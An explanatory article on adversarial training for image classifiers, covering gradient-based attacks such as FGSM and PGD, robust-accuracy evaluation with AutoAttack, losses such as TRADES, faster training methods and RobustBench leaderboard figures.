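# Adversarial training for image classifiers: how much accuracy it restores, and why it does not identify adversarial inputs

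## Adversarial images, gradient-based attacks and two aims of a defence

Adversarial training helps an image classifier withstand adversarial images by adding such images, with their correct labels, to its training data. An adversarial image is a picture that an attacker has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that neural networks that label ordinary pictures well fail on these altered ones. Researchers have since proposed dozens of defences, and later attacks broke most of them. Adversarial training has held up better than nearly all the others. How much it achieves depends on what the defence is meant to do and how its success is measured.

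### Classifier, loss and gradient

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers and returns one label from a fixed list. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has ten labels, including "cat" and "truck". Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Each number is an integer from 0 to 255, which software usually divides by 255 to give a range from 0 to 1. The network turns these numbers into ten scores, called logits, and the softmax function turns the logits into ten probabilities that add up to one. The classifier returns the label with the highest probability.

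The loss is a single number for how wrong that answer is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability $p_y$ that the network gives to the correct label $y$:

$$L(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_y$$

Here $x$ is the image and $\theta$ denotes the network's weights. The loss is about 0.11 when $p_y = 0.9$ and about 2.30 when $p_y = 0.1$. Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

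An attacker uses the same gradient calculation, but holds the weights fixed and differentiates the loss with respect to the image. One backward pass through the network gives this gradient, $\nabla_x L$, which consists of 3,072 slopes, one per pixel value. A positive slope means that raising that pixel value raises the loss. Moving every value in the direction that raises the loss makes the correct label less probable.

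*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why tiny changes to an image can be enough to fool a classifier. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 pixel values and every weight has size 0.01. If the attacker moves each value by 8/255 in the direction that raises the score, the score increases by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and typically shift the score by about 0.017. With the same limit on the change to each pixel value, the attacker's effect on the score grows with the size of the image. The paper argues that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same effect to make them vulnerable.

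### The perturbation limit

Without some restriction the attacker could simply replace a cat with a truck. The usual restriction is a perturbation limit, written ε, under the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value:

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$$

The common setting for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255, which lets an attacker raise or lower every one of an image's 3,072 values by up to 8 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. A value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, but a value of 3 can only range from 0 to 11 because the result must still be a valid image. With up to 17 choices per value, one picture has up to roughly $10^{3780}$ permitted versions. Attackers search by gradient because there are too many to check.

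The limit, ε, depends on the data. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) used 8/255 for most CIFAR-10 models and 4/255 for a model trained on the larger photographs of ImageNet. They used 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale for MNIST, whose handwritten digits stay legible under much larger changes. Accuracy under attack is therefore hard to interpret without knowing ε.

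The premise is that a change within the limit leaves what the picture shows, and therefore its correct label, unchanged. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) conceded that the limit is unrealistic, since real attackers have no reason to respect it. They defended it as a well-defined test, arguing that a model that fails it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

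### FGSM, BIM and PGD

The simplest gradient attack takes one step. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, moves every pixel value by the full ε in its uphill direction:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

The sign function keeps the direction of each slope and discards its size. This step is exactly the most damaging change within the limit for logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, but only an approximation of it for a deep network, because the slopes may be different 8 levels away from the original image.

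The Basic Iterative Method (BIM) deals with this by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, defined it as

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big\}$$

where α is the step size and Clip pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the original or left the range 0 to 255. Take ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, and follow three pixel values through six steps. The signs are made up for illustration; the arithmetic is the method's own.

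| Step | Value starting at 120 | Value starting at 60 | Value starting at 253 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + → 122 | − → 58 | + → 255 |
| 2 | + → 124 | − → 56 | + → 255 (clipped) |
| 3 | + → 126 | + → 58 | + → 255 (clipped) |
| 4 | + → 128 | − → 56 | + → 255 (clipped) |
| 5 | + → 128 (clipped) | − → 54 | − → 253 |
| 6 | − → 126 | − → 52 | + → 255 |

The first value moves in one direction and reaches its limit of 128 after four steps of 2 levels. The fifth step would take it to 130, but clipping returns it to 128. The second value reverses direction once, when the slope changes sign at the new image, a correction FGSM could not have made. It reaches 52 only at the sixth step. Kurakin and colleagues used steps of one level, and took ten of them for ε = 8. On ImageNet they found that FGSM halved the accuracy of an undefended network even at the smallest ε they tested, and that BIM made it misclassify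 more images with finer changes, as long as ε stayed below 48 levels.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, repeats the same update from a random starting point:

$$x_0 = x + u, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big)$$

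Here $u$ is random noise within the limit, and the projection Π returns the nearest permitted image. Under the L∞ norm, Π clips each pixel value to its permitted range, so the formula is the same as BIM's after the first line. The random start lets the attacker try again from different starting points. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 starting points around single test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

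The overlap between BIM and PGD is clear in two attack libraries. In *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018) describe the BIM in their widely used library as a special case of PGD, with the L∞ norm and no random initialisation. (A few lines later they say the two differ in PGD's projection step, but BIM's clipping is the same step.) CleverHans implements both attacks in a single class, where setting the random start to zero selects BIM. Croce and Hein call the attack PGD whether or not it starts from a random point. Carlini and colleagues conclude that running both attacks on a model is less useful than running one of them and a different kind of attack.

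### Measuring accuracy under attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under every attack tried within the limit. Suppose a classifier labels ten test images correctly, but attack A fools it on images 1 to 4 and attack B fools it on images 3 to 6. Each attack alone leaves six of the ten correct, so the average over the two attacks is 60%. But the classifier labels only images 7 to 10 correctly under both attacks, so its robust accuracy is 40%. Robust accuracy measured this way is an upper bound, because trying another attack can only lower it or leave it unchanged.

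An attack can fail even when the network is not robust. If the network's logits are very large, $p_y$ comes so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow and leaves the image unchanged. Researchers call this kind of failure gradient masking. Dividing all the logits by a constant restores the gradient without changing the network's labels. Croce and Hein showed on one CIFAR-10 model that PGD then measured the model's robustness much more accurately.

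AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built partly for this reason, is a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that ignores the scale of the logits. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. The defence fails on an image if any of the four fools the classifier. On one CIFAR-10 model, the four attacks separately left 40.0%, 32.3%, 79.3% and 20.4% of test images correctly classified, and together they left 18.5%. FAB's 79.3% equals the model's accuracy on clean images, so it found no new errors. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and it has since become the standard one. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to rank defended models, of which it had more than 120 by the count in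 *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). However, not every implementation called AutoAttack uses the same four attacks. The default list in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion* documentation includes plain PGD and an older attack called DeepFool, but not FAB.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights of the model under test and computes gradients on it directly. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the altered images on another model and then uses them against the model under test, which often works because different networks tend to make the same mistakes. Transfer attacks are normally weaker, so a model that resists white-box attacks but is fooled by transferred images probably has masked gradients.

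An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence, including all of its parts. Carlini and colleagues consider adaptive attacks the most important part of any evaluation, and see very limited value in tests against attackers who do not know about the defence. Three of AutoAttack's four attacks are white-box, but AutoAttack is fixed in advance and designed only to change the predicted label. It is not designed to evade a component that rejects suspicious images.

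### Two meanings of "adversarial example"

Kurakin and colleagues call every image their methods produce adversarial, although they note that none of the methods guarantees a misclassification. Croce and Hein define an adversarial sample as a point that is within the limit and that the classifier gets wrong. Carlini and colleagues also require an error, and note that papers disagree on whether the classifier must have labelled the original image correctly.

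Below, an *adversarial input* is any image that an attacker has altered within the limit to make the classifier mislabel it, whether or not the attempt works. One that fools the classifier is a *successful adversarial input*. An unaltered image from the dataset is a *clean input*.

Against an undefended network, the broad and narrow meanings count nearly the same number of adversarial inputs, because almost every attacked image is misclassified. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) attacked only images that their CIFAR-10 network had labelled correctly. The network's accuracy on those images fell to 7% after FGSM and to under 1% after BIM. If a better-defended classifier labels 500 of 1,000 attacked images correctly, the broad meaning counts all 1,000 as adversarial, while the narrow meaning counts only the 500 that were mislabelled. The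 narrow meaning also makes "accuracy on adversarial examples" zero by definition, so that accuracy cannot be used to measure what adversarial training improves.

### Two aims: the right label or a flag

Nicolae and colleagues divide defences into those that harden the model and those that detect adversarial inputs while the model runs, and Feinman and colleagues make the same distinction. Hardening aims to give an altered picture of a cat its benign label, meaning the correct label of the original picture, so that both are classified as "cat". A detector should instead raise an alarm for the altered picture but not for the original.

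Robust accuracy measures only the first. A detector needs its own measures. It usually gives each image a suspicion score and flags the image if the score exceeds a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs it flags; the false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags by mistake. Take four clean images with scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and four adversarial ones with 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9:

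| Threshold | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| 0.35 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |

Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for all thresholds gives the ROC curve, and the area under it is the AUC. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Of the 16 pairs here, the adversarial image scores higher in 14, so the AUC is 14/16, or 0.875. A detector that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

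When adversarial images are rare, even a detector with a high AUC can raise mostly false alarms. If 10 images in 10,000 are adversarial, a detector with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% raises 9 correct alarms and about 500 false ones. For this reason, Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, do not report the full AUC, and they set the threshold from a false-positive rate chosen in advance, such as 1%. Their detector also depends on the narrow meaning of "adversarial". Its score is high when an image fits some other class better than the one the classifier chose, as one expects of a successful adversarial input. The score is not particularly expected to rise for an altered image of a cat that the classifier still labels "cat".

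## How adversarial training works

Ordinary training lowers the loss on each image as it comes from the dataset. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst version of that image that the perturbation limit permits. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as one problem nested inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

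Here δ is the attacker's change to the image, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of labelled images. The inner maximum is an attack, which finds the permitted change that makes the loss largest while the weights are fixed. The outer minimum is training, which finds weights that keep the average of those largest losses small. The label $y$ is the same for every δ, so the classifier is trained to output "cat" for every permitted version of a cat picture, and the objective does not reward it for telling an altered version from the original.

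Min-max problems of this type date back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s. Goodfellow and colleagues had already described adversarial training as minimising a worst-case error. The formula is still the standard way to state the method, and *Defense That Attacks* (2025), for example, uses it.

If the inner maximum for an image is below log 2, about 0.69, the correct label has a probability above one half on every permitted version, so no attack within the limit can change the answer. But nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network. Training instead uses the loss that PGD reaches, which is at most the true maximum. A low training loss therefore shows resistance to PGD, but resistance to other attacks has to be tested separately.

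### One training step

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues set ε to 8/255 and ran seven PGD steps of 2/255 each. One update of the weights goes like this:

1. Take a batch of training images, say 128, with their labels.
2. Run the seven PGD steps on each image from a random start.
3. Give each altered image the label of its original.
4. Compute the average loss on the altered images and its gradient with respect to the weights, and move the weights a small step against that gradient.
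5. Discard the altered images and take the next batch.

The model's weights have changed by the time it sees the same image again, in the next pass through the training set (an epoch). The attack then starts from a new random point, which is why Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in using several starting points per batch.

Adversarial images become less effective as the network trains, so a set prepared in advance would soon contribute very little to training. In *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, Gupta, Dube and Verma tested a fully trained network on images that PGD had computed against earlier versions of it. The network classified images from the early epochs almost as accurately as clean ones.

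The attack in step 2 also has to be strong. In *You Only Propagate Once*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained MNIST networks with 5, 10 and 40 PGD steps, then attacked each network with 40 steps. Accuracy under attack was 42%, 77% and 97% respectively. The network has to be large enough too. Mądry and colleagues found that very small MNIST networks became accurate classifiers with ordinary training, but gave every image the same label after PGD training.

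### Why the gradient at the worst case is usable

Step 4 appears to leave out the possibility that a different altered image becomes the worst one once the weights change. PGD picked the altered image for the current weights, and the gradient is computed with that image held fixed.

Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, says that for small steps this does not matter. Write φ(θ) for the largest loss on one image. If a single change δ\* attains it, and the loss is smooth in the weights, then

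$$\nabla \varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)$$

Suppose an image had only three permitted versions, with losses of 0.4, 0.9 and 2.1. If the weights change by a small enough amount, all three losses shift slightly, but the third version still has the highest loss. The maximum loss therefore changes by exactly as much as the third version's loss, so the gradient of that version's loss is the right one to follow in training.

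Real networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions. Their layers contain functions with kinks, where no gradient exists, though training practically never lands on one. But if two versions of an image tie for the highest loss, and raising some weight increases one loss and decreases the other, then changing that weight in either direction does not lower the maximum. Mądry and colleagues state a corollary that also covers ties, but they prove only that a step along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, which does not imply that the opposite step lowers it.

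The larger gap is that PGD finds a local maximum, which need not be the worst change available. Mądry and colleagues answer that the gradient is still correct for an attacker confined to the region where that local maximum is the highest point. Each update therefore repairs the weak spot that PGD found but may not repair others. Experiments suggest that this is good enough in practice. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the loss on attacked training images fell consistently during training. PGD runs from many random starts also ended with tightly clustered losses, which makes it less likely that PGD regularly misses a much worse change.

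### Three losses

With the min-max objective, the classifier is trained only on attacked images. Older versions of adversarial training mix attacked images with clean ones. TRADES, a later version, compares the classifier's predictions on clean images with its predictions on the attacked versions.

Goodfellow and colleagues used a mixture:

$$\alpha\, L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, L(\theta, x_{\text{adv}}, y)$$

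*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2015) used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) to alter each training image, and gave the losses on the clean and altered versions equal weight (α = 0.5). *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) adapted adversarial training to ImageNet. In each batch of 32 images, it replaced 16 with altered versions and gave each of those a weight of 0.3, compared with 1 for a clean image, so altered images carried about 23% of the weight in the loss. It also drew a new ε, the maximum change to any pixel, for every altered image, because networks trained at a fixed ε became robust only to that value. Accuracy on clean images fell only slightly, from 78.4% to 77.6%, but the attacks used in training took a single step, and the network did not resist iterative attacks.

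Mądry and colleagues dropped the clean images from training. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, measured the effect of this choice on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Training on half clean and half attacked images gave 84.7% accuracy on clean images and 37.6% under attack. Training only on attacked images lowered clean accuracy to 79.6% but raised accuracy under attack to 41.9%.

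TRADES comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They start by splitting the errors under attack in two. Some images the classifier gets wrong even when clean. Others it gets right when clean, but they lie so close to a decision boundary that a permitted change carries them across. One of their CIFAR-10 models labelled 84.9% of clean images correctly and 56.6% under PGD. Its error under attack, 43.4%, is 15.1% of the first kind and 28.3% of the second. TRADES gives each kind its own term:

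$$L(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of probabilities that the network gives for image $x$. Zhang and colleagues allow several loss functions in the second term. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes the form that uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, with the two arguments in the opposite order. The divergence measures how far apart two lists of probabilities are and is zero when they agree. If a two-label classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the altered one, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. With 1/λ = 6, the penalty is about 1.36, far more than the clean loss of 0.11, so training mainly works to close the gap between the two outputs.

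TRADES also uses a different attack, which searches for the altered image that moves the classifier's output furthest from its output on the clean image, regardless of the label. The difference and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, so Zhang and colleagues add a very small amount of random noise to the image before starting the search.

The factor 1/λ sets the balance. On a mid-sized CIFAR-10 network, raising it from 0.1 to 1 to 5 took accuracy under PGD from 26.5% to 44.7% to 50.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.0% to 81.7%. Zhang and colleagues also compared the losses on a larger network, with ε = 0.031 (about 8/255) and a 20-step PGD attack:

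| Loss | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed, after Kurakin and colleagues | 85.3% | 45.9% |
| Attacked images only | 87.3% | 47.0% |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 1 | 88.6% | 49.1% |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 6 | 84.9% | 56.6% |

The figures come from one attack, so they are upper bounds on robust accuracy. They also show lower accuracy on clean images with the mixed loss than with training only on attacked images. Tsipras and colleagues found the reverse, but differences of a point or two between separate implementations probably mean little. The gain from TRADES at 1/λ = 6 is too large for such differences to explain. *You Only Propagate Once* reports a smaller gain, from 41.6% to 44.5%, with a smaller network.

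All three losses train the classifier to give the altered image its benign label. The mixed and attacked-only losses do this directly, by attaching the label to the altered image. TRADES does it in two steps. Its first term pulls the output for the clean image towards the benign label, and its penalty pulls the output for the altered image towards the output for the clean one. Only TRADES explicitly penalises any difference between the two outputs. Its penalty does not contain the label, so it can also use unlabelled images.

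### The cost, and ways of cutting it

Each PGD step needs a full forward and backward pass through the network, which takes about as much computation as an ordinary weight update. With K steps of PGD, one update takes about K + 1 of these passes, or eight for the seven-step recipe. Measured slowdowns vary around this estimate. For ten-step training, *You Only Propagate Once* reports 2,713 minutes against 233 for ordinary training, a factor of nearly 12, while Gupta and colleagues measured factors of six to seven. ImageNet training required so much computation that two early efforts used 53 and 128 GPUs.

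In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) noticed that the backward pass that computes the gradient for the weights can also compute the gradient for the image with almost no extra computation. Their method uses each pass both to update the weights and to move the altered image one step. Because a single step makes a weak attack, they repeat each batch m times in a row and divide the number of epochs by m, which keeps the total work the same. With m = 8 on CIFAR-10, training took 785 minutes, compared with 5,418 for seven-step PGD training. Their classifier's accuracy was 46.8% under a 20-step PGD attack and 86.0% on clean images, compared with 45.8% and 87.3% for the PGD-trained classifier. They also trained an ImageNet classifier in two days on one machine with four GPUs.

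The name "free" compares the method's training time with that of the ordinary training Shafahi and colleagues ran, which took 780 minutes. *Fast is better than free* (2020) points out that ordinary CIFAR-10 training can be done in minutes. Gupta and colleagues add that finding a good m may take several runs, since too large a value reduces clean accuracy.

YOPO, the method of *You Only Propagate Once*, exploits the fact that the attacker's change enters the network only through its first layer. By the chain rule, the gradient for the image is the gradient for the first layer's output multiplied by the first layer's own derivative. Computing the former takes a pass through the whole network; the latter is cheap. YOPO computes the expensive factor once, holds it fixed for several attack steps, and then refreshes it. The version in the table below makes five full passes with three cheap steps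 after each, so the altered image moves 15 times. All rows are for the same large network on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Minutes | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 233 | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 3 steps | 1,134 | 90.1% | 39.2% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 2,713 | 87.3% | 47.0% |
| "Free", m = 8 | 667 | 86.3% | 47.0% |
| YOPO, 5 passes × 3 steps | 476 | 86.7% | 48.0% |

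Simply using fewer PGD steps saves time but lowers accuracy under attack. The "free" method and YOPO mostly avoid that loss, and the difference between them is slight. Shafahi and colleagues also reached 48.0% with the "free" method when they used YOPO's network and batch size and set m = 10.

Changing the training schedule can also reduce computation. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) keeps each image's perturbation from one epoch to the next, so the attack does not restart from scratch. Gupta and colleagues train on clean images first and switch to PGD once the clean training loss levels off, which cuts training time by a factor of up to 2.5 with comparable or better accuracy. The switch must come before the scheduled cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates), because the network adapts poorly to attacked images after that cut.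 One-step training needs even less computation, at about two passes per update, but its resistance to multi-step attacks can suddenly collapse. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues were still working to prevent this failure in *SORA* (2026).

### What the objective does to the weights: a linear example

The inner maximum has an exact solution for a linear classifier. The example here simplifies one by Tsipras and colleagues.

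Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1. Each input has one strong feature with value $y$ and 100 weak features, each with value $0.05y$. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the sign of the sum. Its margin is that sum times $y$, so a positive margin means a correct answer. The attacker can change each feature by up to ε = 0.1.

If all 101 weights are 1, the margin on a clean input is 1 + 100 × 0.05 = 6. The strongest attack shifts every feature by 0.1 against the label. The strong feature drops from 1 to 0.9, and each weak one from 0.05 to −0.05. The margin becomes 0.9 − 100 × 0.05 = −4.1, so the classifier is wrong on every input. The attack works because the weak features together contribute more to the margin than the strong one, and the shift reverses their signs.

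For general weights, with $w_s$ on the strong feature and $w_i$ on the weak ones, the worst-case margin is

$$m = w_s + 0.05\sum_i w_i - 0.1\Big(|w_s| + \sum_i |w_i|\Big)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the same penalty, ε times the sum of the absolute weights, for logistic regression. The logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$ falls as the margin $m$ rises, so adversarial training pushes $m$ up. A positive weak weight adds $0.05w_i$ to the margin, but the attack subtracts $0.1w_i$, for a net decrease of $0.05w_i$. A negative weak weight lowers the margin under attack by $0.15|w_i|$. The best value for every weak weight is therefore zero. Each unit of the strong weight raises the worst-case margin by 0.9. With $w_s = 1$ and the weak weights at zero, the margin is 1 on clean inputs and 0.9 under attack.

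Without an attacker, the penalty disappears and each weak weight adds $0.05w_i$, so ordinary training uses the weak features. On data this simple, gradient descent from zero makes the weights proportional to the feature values, which are 1 for the strong feature and 0.05 for each weak one, rather than weighting every weak feature at 1. The resulting classifier still classifies correctly under the attack, with a margin of 0.65.

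Ordinary training fails because of the noise in the original example, where the strong feature agrees with the label only, say, 95% of the time. Each weak feature is a random draw with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, so it is nearly useless alone, but thousands of them together are very informative. Tsipras and colleagues prove that with 10,000 weak features and η = 0.04, an ordinary linear classifier (a support vector machine) reaches over 99% accuracy on clean inputs but less than 1% under attack with ε = 0.08. Minimising the adversarial loss instead gives 95% accuracy in both cases, because the classifier relies on the strong feature alone. No training method could recover the other four points of clean accuracy and stay as robust, because they also prove that on this data any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack.

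A similar pattern appeared with real images, in linear classifiers trained to tell handwritten 5s from 7s at ε = 0.2. The ordinary classifier put weight even on pixels that barely correlated with the label. The adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation, and it was about 75% accurate on attacked test images, against 15% for the ordinary classifier.

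## Direct attacks on trained models: how much accuracy is restored

The most direct test of adversarial training is to attack the trained network, with full access to its weights, and count the test images it still labels correctly. Mądry and colleagues did this on two datasets and got very different results.

The MNIST network was small, with two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. After ordinary training it labelled 99.2% of clean digits correctly, but only 6.4% after FGSM at ε = 0.3. The CIFAR-10 network was a ResNet, a standard design for image networks, with layers ten times wider than usual. After ordinary training it labelled 95.2% of clean images correctly. Under multi-step PGD, ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks label almost no images correctly.

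Mądry and colleagues then trained both networks on PGD images and attacked them again:

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, short run | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| PGD, strongest run | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 starts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| PGD images from a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

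On MNIST, adversarial training restored most of the lost accuracy and lowered accuracy on clean digits by less than half a point. On CIFAR-10, it restored about half of the lost accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by eight points. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result significant but "still far from satisfactory".

The CIFAR-10 figures also depend heavily on the attack. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated accuracy by ten points. Testing with images computed on an ordinarily trained copy of the network would have overstated it far more, since the defended network labelled 86.0% of those correctly, almost the same share as for clean images. White-box PGD lowered accuracy the most, so there is no sign of masked gradients.

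Network size matters because a robust classifier can need a much more complicated boundary than an ordinary one. An ordinary classifier's boundary only has to separate the training images by class, while a robust classifier's boundary must also stay out of a box around each image, extending ε in every direction. Mądry and colleagues repeatedly doubled the size of a very small MNIST network and found that the loss on attacked images fell as the network grew.

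Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2019) tested BIM on MNIST at the same ε in *Using Intuition from Empirical Properties to Simplify Adversarial Training Defense*. An ordinary network's accuracy fell below 10%, the level of random guessing, once BIM took more than four steps. A network trained on a mixture of clean and ten-step BIM images scored 93.3% under ten-step BIM and 93.2% under 30 steps.

*Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Khalil and Khreishah, 2020) compares BIM with PGD on an MNIST network trained on one-step attacks. The network's accuracy was 96.4% under FGSM, 74.0% under 30-step BIM and 54.8% under 30-step PGD. Retraining it with a smaller learning rate lowered accuracy to 19.9% under BIM and 1.2% under PGD. BIM starts exactly at the original image, which made this network look much stronger than it was. Such a wide gap between BIM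 and PGD is less likely after PGD training, because the starting point then makes little difference to the final loss.

### The 2018 re-test

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had just accepted, and circumvented seven. Those seven had obfuscated gradients, also called masked gradients. The paper introduced three attack techniques for three kinds of obfuscation. One of them, BPDA, runs the defended network unchanged but computes the gradient using a smooth approximation of any step that has no useful gradient.

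Adversarial training remained effective in the re-test. Liu and colleagues cite this result as the reason for calling it the most successful defence, since its resistance does not depend on obfuscated gradients. This fits how PGD training works, because it needs informative gradients at every update. If the gradients vanished, the network would be training on nearly unaltered images.

### Present figures from RobustBench

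RobustBench gives each model two scores. The first is its accuracy under AutoAttack with a fixed limit on perturbation size. The second, the "best known" robust accuracy, is the lowest accuracy from any recorded evaluation, and RobustBench ranks models by this score. A separate column marks models for which AutoAttack may be unreliable.

The two scores are usually equal or nearly so, but the second is needed because a few models do worse under other attacks. The CIFAR-10 model that scored 18.5% under AutoAttack fell to 7.4% with extra random restarts. MeanSparse, a 2024 method, adds an operation to an already trained network. When its developers applied it to the leading CIFAR-10 model, the modified model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% with BPDA, slightly below the original model's score.

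In April 2026 the CIFAR-10 leaderboard at ε = 8/255 listed 98 defended models and one ordinary model for comparison. The top model came from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). It overtook models from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), which had benefited from training on large sets of synthetic images. All the networks below are WideResNets, whose names give the number of layers and then the width as a multiple of the standard width.

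| Training | Network | Synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28-10 | none | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 34-10 | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| *Better Diffusion Models* | 70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Years of stronger attacks have only modestly lowered the accuracy measured for the older defences. Mądry and colleagues' defence is less than two points below the 45.8% they first reported, and TRADES is about three and a half points below its 56.6% under PGD. The fast training methods differ more than they did under PGD, with YOPO at 44.83% and "free" training at 41.47%. Several other models from 2019 and 2020 papers, two of them accepted at major conferences, score below 2%.

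Accuracy is much lower on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size but 100 classes. The top CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench in April 2026 had 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy, again at 8/255.

On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, the usual limit is 4/255, so the attacker has half as much room. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 76.5% on clean images and 0% under attack. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, report four adversarially trained models on the same 1,000 test images:

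| Model | AutoAttack | PGD, 100 steps | Clean | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 62.3% | 63.9% | 79.7% | 196.5 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1% | 61.7% | 78.8% | 197.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 49.7% | 52.2% | 74.7% | 86.6 |
| ResNet-101 | 42.2% | 46.5% | 71.0% | 44.5 |

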